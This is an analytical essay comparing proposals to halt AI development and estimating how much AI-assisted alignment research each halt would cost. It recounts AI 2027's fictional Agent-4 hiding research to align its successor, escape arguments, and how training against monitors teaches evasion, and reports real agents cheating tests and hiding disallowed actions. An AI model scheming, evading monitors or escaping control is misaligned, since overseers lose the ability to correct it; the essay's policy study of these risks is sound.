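The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have the previous model, Agent-3, design something more transparent, even if it is less capable. Company leaders are interested, but they worry that a pause could let China take the lead. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and after a public outcry the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company. The chief executive suggests retraining Agent-4, monitoring it better and continuing at almost full speed as a compromise.

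The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. In the racing ending, it hears the same evidence and votes 6–4 to continue, so the two endings differ by two people's votes.

### From 70-fold to 20-fold and back

OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but cuts off the copies' shared memory so that they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which roughly quintuples its expertise, since only about ten of its own people had experience of this kind of work. The enlarged team finds that Agent-4 has been hiding major discoveries about how AI models work inside, which it meant to use on Agent-5. The company then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models to continue the work.

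The replacement, Safer-1, is a deliberate step back. Agent-4 reasons in what the authors call neuralese, long lists of numbers that the network passes back to itself. A model that reasons in words has to pass its thoughts along one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits,

about as much as a single number inside the network. Neuralese passes along thousands of such numbers at once, possibly over 1,000 times as much information, but people can't read it. Safer-1 reasons in English. Its developers avoid training the written reasoning to look nice, because that could teach the model to keep its real reasoning out of sight.

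OpenBrain gives up a lot of speed for readability. By this point Agent-4 could make AI research go 70 times faster, while Safer-1 makes it go 20 times faster. In a month, Agent-4 could make progress that would take nearly six years unaided, compared with 20 months' worth for Safer-1. Even so, OpenBrain's multiplier during the slowdown is about 13 times what it was in the scenario's early 2026, when AI made the company's progress only 1.5 times faster.

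According to a footnote, OpenBrain uses Agent-4, the model it wants to stop, to help train its replacement, Safer-1, because people without such help could hardly keep up. As precautions, the team builds on the pre-training of a much older model, rewords Safer-1's thoughts to disrupt any hidden messages, and has separate copies make, explain and carry out the plans for large tasks.

| Model | Date | Research speed-up | Who can follow its reasoning | Alignment |
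|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | October 2027 | 70-fold | No trusted overseer | Misaligned |
| Safer-1 | By November 2027 | 20-fold | Humans | Misaligned |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Not given; capability roughly that of October's Agent-4 | Humans | Aligned |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200-fold | Safer-2 | Researchers accept the safety case |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not given | Earlier AI systems | Researchers disagree |

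Throughout this sequence, AI systems do most of the thinking and all of the coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that hundreds of top researchers would need many years to do the same work without AI. The humans review the experiment reports and safety cases (arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe), argue with one another and decide what to do next.

Safer-1 is still misaligned because its training has barely changed, but anyone reading its reasoning would soon notice a plot, so it is a good test subject. The researchers try a new training method, read the resulting model's thoughts to see which of the company's principles took hold, and repeat this through many misaligned models. They might also use around 40% of the training compute for alignment instead of 1%. The result is Safer-2, which is aligned, has readable reasoning, and is about as capable as the model they shut down.

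For Safer-3, OpenBrain returns to a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's. Humans can no longer follow the model's reasoning, so they depend on Safer-2 to explain it. By February 2028, about four months after the vote, Safer-3 is better than the top human experts at nearly every cognitive task and well beyond the stopped model. Two months later, OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence. AI systems wrote most of the tests and safety case for Safer-4, and the alignment team can't agree on whether to believe them. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind.

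### What kind of line this is

OpenBrain halts when it discovers that a model seems to be working against the company. This line doesn't require anyone to predict which level of capability will be dangerous, and a company whose models never showed such signs would never have to stop. The halt also applies only to Agent-4. OpenBrain gives up that model, but no rule prevents it from building an equally capable one, and it soon does.

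The line comes very late, when AI already does nearly all the research, so alignment researchers have far more capable assistants than they would under the 2023 letter, PauseAI's proposal or MIRI's draft. During the halt they can still use Agent-3, then Safer-1 and its successors. The scenario's strongest case for a late stop is that a team of humans and AI systems does alignment work in a few months that would otherwise take many years.

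But OpenBrain already had a great deal of AI help before it stopped, and part of the problem was that it relied too much on Agent-3's research. Agent-3 could code experiments quickly, but nobody could trust it to tell a good solution from one that merely looked good. Bowkis and colleagues describe this problem with fuzzy tasks. The situation improved after the vote partly because OpenBrain had a better assistant, whose reasoning people could read, and partly because several dozen more people were there to judge its work.

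The slowdown ending states no condition for resuming development. In practice, OpenBrain resumes when its own researchers and leaders are satisfied, and by February they are willing to accept a model that no human can understand directly. OpenBrain goes ahead with a superintelligence while its alignment team is still arguing about it. By contrast, PauseAI would require a guarantee of safety, and the Statement on Superintelligence calls for broad scientific consensus.

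### Catching the model in time

In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms gives a personal view that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". One piece of luck is that somebody catches Agent-4 before the vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves think it very plausible that nobody would. Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman, especially at AI research, and a real company might put less effort or expertise into looking than the one in the scenario. A model might also need very little sabotage to align its successor to itself, which would leave less evidence to find.

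A line like this therefore works only if a model becomes capable of scheming before it can hide its scheming, and somebody looks closely in between. In the racing ending, that period is short. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-5 then ensures that the committee never sees evidence alarming enough to make it stop.

Even when evidence does appear, people can reasonably disagree about it. OpenBrain had ignored its AI lie detectors because they gave so many false alarms. Suppose that one model in ten is really scheming, and that a test catches 90% of the schemers but also goes off for 30% of the honest models. The chance that a model is scheming when the test goes off is

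(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25.

In a hypothetical case where three in four alarms are false, an executive who ignored one would usually be right. A company might therefore dismiss a real warning without being especially reckless. Using several tests would help a lot, provided that they didn't all go wrong for the same reason.

Deciding beforehand what counts as enough evidence would also help. In August, the government and OpenBrain agree to set up a system for emergency shutdown of any data centre where someone detects something suspicious. A month later, plenty looks suspicious, and a series of tense meetings follows. A written rule, such as stopping whenever two different tests give a warning, would make it harder for leaders to raise the standard of proof once they saw what they would lose by halting. But a model with access to the rule would be able to identify which tests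 it had to pass.

Real warning signs have since appeared. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers described reported cases of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests and hacking real companies as "a warning shot to us all". One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) thought that most people either never heard about a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, or dismissed it as hype. The commenter thought governments and AI company employees took the risks seriously.

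Public pressure helps decide the committee's vote in the scenario, where 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The AI Futures Project says its prediction about public attention has been its biggest error so far. The survey it chose as a measure showed no increase, though its forecasters had the impression that people were paying much more attention to AI than a year earlier. If that impression is wrong, a real committee might feel less pressure to stop than the fictional one.

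Harms also objects that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, would know that the committee might shut it down, and would escape from its data centre as a precaution. One of the scenario's authors replied that escaping would be riskier than staying, because the company would react much more harshly to an attempted escape than to lies about research if it caught Agent-4, and because escaped copies would fall behind rivals that still had huge data centres. This reply is plausible for a model that expects to keep the company's trust, but less convincing once the company starts to suspect it, and the authors admit they could be wrong.

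### Reasoning that people can read

The recovery depends on Safer-1 writing down what it is really thinking. Harms approves of OpenBrain not directly rewarding the model for innocent-looking thoughts, but warns that developers who select hard for agents that seem safe are still using what AI safety researchers call "The Most Forbidden Technique", training a model against the method they use to monitor it. The model may then learn to evade the monitor instead of becoming safe.

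The warning applies to how OpenBrain arrives at Safer-2. The team trains many models, reads their thoughts and keeps the training method that produces the best ones. Some methods might produce aligned models, while others might produce models that only write as if they were aligned, and both kinds would pass. This problem needn't be fatal, because choosing among a few hundred training methods puts much less pressure on the written reasoning than adjusting billions of weights to improve it. Holding back some tests that play no part in the choice would be sensible.

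Models that reason readably also have to remain useful for research. The 20-fold figure is a guess, and AI 2027 calls its estimates of such speed-ups highly uncertain. If a model that reasons in English could make research only three times faster, OpenBrain might need years to rebuild what it had given up, but it has only months. However, companies may never give up readable reasoning. AI 2027, published in April 2025, says that no leading company was known to use neuralese in its best models, and it expects companies to start around April 2027. It says that if the first systems to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the outlook will be better.

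### Giving up a lead

A developer that slows down alone uses up its lead. If it is L months ahead and continues at a fraction s of its rival's pace, the rival catches up after

L / (1 − s)

months. With a two-month lead, OpenBrain could stop completely for two months or go at half DeepCent's pace for four. In the story its lead has gone by December, about two months after the vote.

OpenBrain regains its lead mainly because the President steps in. He uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times what DeepCent has. The competitors agree because their leaders get a place in the new organisation. OpenBrain applies the line to itself, but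 it can do so only because the government removes its American competitors.

The slowdown ending also puts a lot of power in few hands. A committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials oversees the most capable AI in the United States, and some of them fantasise about taking over the world. Keeping the AI's reasoning readable gives some protection here too, because people who can spot a misaligned model can also spot one that is secretly loyal to a committee member.

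OpenBrain's halt line protects the world from Agent-4 but not from the model built by the Chinese company DeepCent. DeepCent suspects that its model has the same fault as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick alignment method that doesn't work. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a joint halt and several other options but agree on none, mostly because neither government wants to look weak or trusts the other to comply. By the summer of 2028, China has a misaligned superintelligence. The story still ends well for most people because the American system is stronger and aligned, and the two systems make a deal.

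Harms doubts that leaders would go even this far. In Harms's experience, people's worry about misalignment depends heavily on their prior beliefs, and a president used to managing people may conclude that the company just needs better oversight. Harms isn't firm on this, because people with an engineering background, such as Elon Musk or Sam Altman, might influence the decision. Harms also expects that any country that rolls back its models would be overtaken, and that if both countries paused, people who wanted to go faster would take models elsewhere and start again. Harms thinks only a global moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

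Harms also expected a closer race among the American companies than the scenario suggests, with no clear leader. One of the authors had come to largely agree, but thought that one company might still be a couple of months ahead a few years later. A closer race leaves less time for a halt. With a two-week lead, a company can halt completely for only two weeks before someone else has a similar model, unless the government acts at once.

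In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 but only two months behind when the committee votes, partly because China steals one of OpenBrain's models. The six-month figure was roughly right. The AI Futures Project put the real gap in 2026 at about seven months on one index of capability, and another version of the same update put it at about four. Either gap would give an American company more time than OpenBrain has at the vote, provided that the gap lasted and the company's American competitors stopped too.

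### Aligning something much smarter

Even if Safer-2 is aligned, it may not be able to align a much smarter successor. A similar attempt fails in the scenario when Agent-4 outgrows its overseer, Agent-3, and learns how to look good to it. A defender of the ending can answer that Agent-3 was misaligned, with a strong bias towards making a good impression, whereas Safer-2 has the right goals and would report problems honestly. That difference is real, but it means everything after Safer-2 depends on the humans having judged Safer-2 correctly.

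The plan then repeats itself, with each model overseeing a more capable one. If each new model has a probability p of being aligned when its predecessor was, the chance that n generations in a row are aligned is

pⁿ.

If each generation of AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that five in a row are aligned is 59%. The odds might improve with each generation, because each aligned model is a better alignment researcher than the last, or they might get worse as the systems become stranger. Tegmark and his students calculated how well weaker systems could supervise stronger ones, and their results were discouraging even under favourable assumptions, which gives some reason to expect trouble.

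The amount of labour is the best reason for optimism. At the September figures, 300,000 AI copies running at 50 times human speed do as much thinking in two months as 2.5 million people do in a year. If alignment mostly needs careful work, even a short halt could be long enough. But humans still have to decide which results to believe, and they don't get any faster. By April 2028 in the scenario, AI systems are tutoring them, and they are still falling further behind the research.

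In August 2026, the interviewer on the podcast episode AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) asked whether humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the good ending. Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, largely agreed, and said that all the authors would accept at least that the fictional developers could not be very confident of success. The team had tried for a while to write a slowdown that would still end well if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment, but had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic because the political assumptions needed for a longer slowdown were so hard to justify.

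The authors looked for a version of this ending that allowed more time and couldn't find one they believed. That is probably more informative than the ending itself. They chose a path that would end well, so its success is poor evidence that a real company could do the same. If they are right about the politics, a halt that starts this late, with a rival this close, will probably be short. It would help only if alignment could be solved in a few months, or if governments had prepared an agreement before the evidence of misalignment appeared.

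### Revised dates

The AI 2027 team never unanimously expected the events to happen as early as 2027. Lifland explained on AXRP that Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the events were as likely as not to have happened, was 2027 when the team started writing and somewhat later by the time they published. The team still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely single years.

Their forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The next update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

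That update also compared the scenario with what had actually happened, and found that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The project didn't calculate a new date for the committee's vote, which comes 30 months after publication in the scenario. Stretching those 30 months in the same way gives

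30 / 0.75 = 40 months, or August 2028,

and at 60% the vote would come in about June 2029. These dates are rough, particularly because the authors were much less sure about 2027 than about the years before it. The project's forecasts also now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any deliberate slowdown, including one like OpenBrain's.

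## Testing the five lines on the same AI systems

Companies have already trained real systems that some of the five lines would forbid and others would allow. Four real systems and one hypothetical one are enough to show where the lines differ.

The oldest system is GPT-4, from March 2023. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (August 2025) are reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, represents the current frontier. The hypothetical system is better than any human at AI research but not at everything else, roughly like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

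Anthropic has not published Fable 5.2's training compute, so the best available estimate is an extrapolation. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs up to 2025 used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that this figure was growing about fivefold a year. That suggests roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a leading model of late 2026, which is 500 times MIRI's Strict Threshold and 50 times PauseAI's limit. The answers below would be the same even if this estimate were ten times too high.

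In the table, "train" means making a new model of the same kind after the line takes effect, and "use" means running a model trained before then. PauseAI's "no" answers would not apply to a developer who could guarantee safety. The answers for the Statement on Superintelligence are based on the narrow reading.

| System | 2023 letter | PauseAI, October 2024 | MIRI's draft | Statement on Superintelligence | *AI 2027* slowdown |
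|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Train: yes. Use: yes | Train: no. Use: if tests find no dangerous capabilities | Train: no. Use: yes | Train: yes. Use: yes | Train: yes. Use: until it seems to be scheming |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Train: unclear. Use: yes | Train: no. Use: if tests find no dangerous capabilities | Train: no. Use: yes | Train: yes. Use: yes | Train: yes. Use: until it seems to be scheming |
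| gpt-oss-120B | Train: unclear. Use: yes | Train: no. Use: if tests find no dangerous capabilities | Train: no. Use: yes | Train: yes. Use: yes | Train: yes. Use: until it seems to be scheming |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Train: no. Use: yes | Train: no. Use: doubtful | Train: no. Use: yes | Train: yes. Use: yes | Train: yes. Use: until it seems to be scheming |
| AI better than any human at AI research | Train: no. Use: yes | Train: no. Use: almost certainly not | Train: no. Use: yes, but not for restricted research | Train: yes. Use: yes | Train: yes. Use: until it seems to be scheming |

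It is unclear whether the letter covers the two downloadable models, because they are better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming but took only a fifth to a quarter of its estimated compute. An official who used compute as the proxy for power, as the Future of Life Institute suggested, would allow both models, but one who took "more powerful" literally would stop them. PauseAI's definition covers both, but only through its capability test, since they are below its other two limits.

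MIRI's draft would stop anyone from training any of the five but would let people run all of them. DeepSeek-R1 is an awkward case because DeepSeek made it by giving its older V3 model further training in reasoning. The draft allows further training of old models, up to 10^23 FLOP. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total and V3 about 3.3 × 10^24, so the extra training came to roughly 7 × 10^23, seven times the allowance. (The difference between two rough estimates is rougher still, but it would have to be very wrong for R1 to fit.)

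The oddest answers are in the bottom row. The 2023 letter and MIRI's draft would both let people keep running an AI better than any human at AI research if its training had finished before the restrictions took effect. Neither organisation would want this. Scher and colleagues write that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained", and their draft assumes that governments will act before such an AI exists.

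Under the statement, companies could train and use this system, because an AI can be superhuman at AI research and still be worse than people at many other cognitive tasks. On the broad reading, they probably could not do either.

The answers for *AI 2027* depend on behaviour, so they are the same for every system, and they may already be out of date for the newest ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have attempted cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. A company with a strict rule to stop using any model that shows signs of scheming might have had to stop using one by now, although OpenBrain's committee in *AI 2027* split 6–4 after seeing worse signs.

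### What the starting date changes

MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, so which assistants alignment researchers can keep using depends on when it takes effect. Nobody would have trained Fable 5.2 if governments had brought the draft into force in November 2025, but everyone could keep using the model if the draft took effect in December 2026.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an idea of how much a delay is worth. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours. Recently the length has doubled about every four months. If that continues, a delay of m months multiplies it by

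2^(m/4),

or 8 for one year and 64 for two.

A year's delay probably matters more to alignment researchers than a tenfold change in the training limit. But software tasks have checkable results, and a model that can work on one alone for twelve hours may still be poor at deciding what is worth studying.

The start date matters for PauseAI's proposal in a different way, because its agency would have to approve each deployment. GPT-4 would probably pass a test for dangerous capabilities, but a current model might not. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks of defensive use, and testers could hardly call that ability harmless. A later start would therefore produce better assistants but also make PauseAI's agency more likely to refuse to approve them.

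### GPT-4 as a research assistant

In May 2023, two months after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI used it to study the neurons of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. A neuron is a simple unit in the network that responds more strongly to some pieces of text than to others. Researchers want to know what each neuron responds to, but it takes a person a while to work that out for just one, and the largest version of GPT-2 has 307,200 of the kind OpenAI studied.

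GPT-4 read passages marked with the strength of a neuron's response to each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron seemed to detect. Then GPT-4 used only that explanation to predict the neuron's responses to text, and a program scored the predictions against the real responses, with 1 for a perfect match.

OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons. A little over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most scored poorly. Explanations written by human contractors also scored poorly, which suggests that the low scores were partly due to the task itself. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short explanation fits them.

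People designed the method, chose the model to study and decided how to score the answers. GPT-4 mostly contributed routine labour, doing a tedious job 307,200 times. That work was useful, but very different from proposing a new way to align a model.

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B have been more useful as subjects of study than as researchers. Because their weights are public, people outside the companies can examine and retrain the models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in exam questions and checked whether reasoning models, including R1, disclosed using them. R1 mentioned the hint in only 39% of the cases where it had used it. No experiment seems to have compared either model's performance at alignment research with people's.

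### Models that run the experiments

Anthropic published such an experiment in April 2026. In the study behind *Automated Alignment Researchers*, agents running on Claude investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. OpenBrain relies on a similar kind of supervision when it has Safer-2 oversee Safer-3.

The experiment has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

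share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In the experiment, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined running time and used about $18,000 of compute. If the floor were 60% correct answers and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean 64.6% correct answers, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

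The result is impressive, and the agents designed every experiment themselves, but they also worked far more hours than the two people. If each person worked a 40-hour week, they spent 80 hours in total, a tenth of the agents' 800, and recovered more of the gap per hour. That hourly comparison is unfair to the agents, though, because the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close. The agents were clearly cheap, at $18,000 for 800 hours, or $22.50 an hour, and a laboratory can run many at once.

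Anthropic also notes that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells. The transfer problem worries me more, because a method for supervising strong models is of little use if it works only on weak ones. Bowkis and colleagues would also expect this kind of failure when agents optimise a score that people can check.

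Deciding what to do next is harder to score. To test it, Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' early 2026 sessions with Claude where the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

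Anthropic included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and Mythos Preview still lost more than a third of the comparisons, so these figures do not show that the model has better judgement than the company's researchers. They are better evidence of a trend, though the models being tested and the model judging them came from the same family.

Anthropic also tests each new model on a narrow task, speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about 3-fold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

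None of these tests shows how much a better model adds to a person's work, which is what a halt would take away. The closest thing is a pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and eight hours of their own working time to speed up a training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so the newer model made them

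8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

times as fast. Both models date from 2026. A halt that arrived between them would have cost researchers almost half their speed on this task, though it is a pilot with a single task, and one where anybody can tell whether the script runs faster.

### Measurements of AI research as a whole

The broader figures come from inside the companies, and they cover AI research in general. Most of that work makes models more capable or keeps the computers running, so the figures are only indirect evidence of how useful AI is for alignment research.

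OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, looks at the tasks the company's researchers hand to AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

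Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months. If they learned to delegate tasks that agents were good at, the success rate would have risen even with the same agents. Success also varies widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference. An alignment team that mostly watches training runs would benefit much more from these agents than one that mostly builds new software.

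The researchers seem to value AI agents' help but distrust their judgement. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But interviewees complained of "AI slop" and said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pre-training.

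Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. By this measure, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely alone. The 26% in the title is a share of all the work, weighted by the time it takes people, so it is not a success rate and is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%. It also depends on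 Claude's ratings of its own role.

Neither figure shows how much faster research goes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

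METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI help. Taken at face value, this gives a speed-up from AI of about

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

This is the nearest real measurement to an AI R&D progress multiplier, although METR measured task scores rather than algorithmic progress. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier in early 2026 was 1.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario on this basis. The AI Futures Project had earlier found overall progress somewhat behind it. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

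Alignment research might speed up by a larger factor, because Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, and a project short of people rather than chips has more to gain from cheap labour. It might also speed up by a smaller factor, because so much of it consists of fuzzy judgements. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on alignment research separately.

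### Reading models with the help of models

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is no longer limited to explaining neurons one at a time. In 2023, GPT-4 could only produce guesses about individual neurons in a much older model. Anthropic has since trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, giving researchers something like a description of what the model is processing, including things that never appear in its answer.

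Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that such tools now underlie some of the monitors the company runs on its models. They also help investigators work out why a model misbehaved. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team had long aimed to explain completely how a model works, but this proved difficult, and it has moved towards work that could help safety within about 18 months.

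The need for such tools is growing because other ways of checking on a model may be getting worse. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as outsiders know, real developers have not switched to the neuralese described in *AI 2027*, but their models' reasoning seems to be getting somewhat harder to read anyway.

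Automated monitoring at least works at a scale that people could not manage. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and found that a monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. An alignment researcher would most want to know how many bad actions the monitors missed, but these figures only show how much reading the monitors save.

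### What each line would have cost so far

The 2023 letter would have delayed AI-assisted alignment research less than the other two lines that limit training directly, if the pause had ended after six months. Development would presumably have resumed where it left off, and researchers in December 2026 would have roughly the assistants they actually had in June. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment might have happened in October instead of April. If governments had kept renewing the pause, researchers would still be using GPT-4, and explaining neurons would be typical of the help it could give them.

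If PauseAI's line had been held from October 2024, models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview would have remained available, subject to the agency's tests. Anthropic's best model at the time could handle software tasks of perhaps 25 minutes, interpolating from the company's figures. On a standard test, AI systems in 2024 could reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data about 20% of the time, and newer systems nearly always succeeded fifteen months later. Researchers would therefore have had a decent programming assistant, but none of the systems that have since carried out research projects of their own.

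If MIRI's draft had taken effect in November 2025, alignment researchers would still have had Claude Opus 4.5 and its competitors. The loss would have been much smaller, but not trivial. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose from 26% around then to 76% in May 2026, and the agents in the April experiment probably also ran on a newer model. However, if the draft had taken effect a year after publication, the earliest date it assumed, its training limits would not have taken away any of the help measured so far. Its restrictions on research could still have reduced that help, because enforcing them might have meant making existing models worse at alignment research.

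On the narrow reading, the Statement on Superintelligence would not have stopped any research yet, because nobody has built a superintelligence. On the broad reading, it could have ended much of the automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2025, leaving researchers in about the same position as MIRI's draft would have.

OpenBrain's line has a date only within the story. A company that followed it would have lost nothing until it found convincing signs of scheming, when it would have given up one model and gone back to the previous one. Going by METR's pilot, the company could then have worked at a little over half speed on some tasks, at least until it had trained a replacement.

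All of these are probably overestimates of what a halt takes away, because people get better at using the models they have. They can let an old model reason for longer, give it better tools or run more copies. A halt would have given them years to learn this, and a strong reason to. (The limits on publication that PauseAI suggests might cover some of these improvements too.)

A halt would also have changed what alignment researchers study. Anthropic's interpretability team now spends part of its time investigating why recent models attacked real systems or hid what they had done. Without those models there would have been less to investigate, and the people and chips used to build them could have been assigned to studying GPT-4 or Opus 4.5. Thousands of researchers studying one model for three years might have learned to read its goals from its weights, or they might have run out of ideas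 by the second year.

The case for the narrow reading of the statement, and for OpenBrain's late stop, rests largely on the help that researchers would get from AI at or above the level of the best human experts. No AI alignment researcher at that level exists to test, so the measurements also leave out the help that the later lines depend on most. *AI 2027* guesses that its readable model makes AI research 20 times faster, while METR's estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic in October is a factor of less than 2.

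## Choosing between an early stop and a late stop

If AI development stops before any system matches the best human alignment researchers, people have to work on alignment with weaker assistants. A later stop gives them better assistants, but those assistants may be able to deceive them, and it may take little further development to produce something worse.

MIRI argues for an early stop. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, argued for a late one, in a plan far more detailed than the slowdown ending of that scenario. Both groups think a race to superintelligence would probably end badly, and both want the United States and China to agree to prevent one. They disagree about how capable AI should become while the agreement lasts.

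### MIRI's reasons for stopping early

Stopping just short of danger requires knowing where the danger starts, and MIRI thinks nobody can predict that. The AI Futures Project itself expects only about two months between AI that outperforms the top experts and superintelligence if companies go at full speed. On that timeline, a government that took two months to recognise expert-level AI would be too late to stop there.

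MIRI also points out that once a company has trained a dangerous model, limits on training are no longer enough. Governments would also have to guard every copy of the weights and check what people were doing with existing chips. Before then, governments only have to prevent anyone from training such a model. This is probably MIRI's best argument, because it applies to a late stop however well governments run it.

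Officials who start counting chips later also have more to find, because factories ship more of them every year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that the AI Futures Project expects governments to track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. If the world's stock grew tenfold before the search began, the missing 1.5% would amount to ten times as much computing power. Officials would have to find 99.85% of the chips to keep the hidden amount the same.

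MIRI has two doubts about the help a late stop is supposed to provide. The first human-level research systems might write code and run experiments well but lack whatever insight alignment requires. They may also be neither aligned nor controllable, in which case their developer could not safely use them for this work.

These doubts needn't both apply to the same system. A model too weak to help is probably also fairly easy to control. MIRI worries that every system will have one problem or the other, which would mean Carlsmith's "sweet spot" does not exist.

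### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project offers *AI 2040* as a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*, and calls the recommended course Plan A. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that he expects superintelligence before 2030 if nobody intervenes, and that 2030 is the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Larsen told Axios, for *First look* (2026), that the aim was to spread development over many years, "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

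The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They locate existing chips and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Training stops worldwide for about a year. Companies then resume training under a shared capability limit, which the governments raise together.

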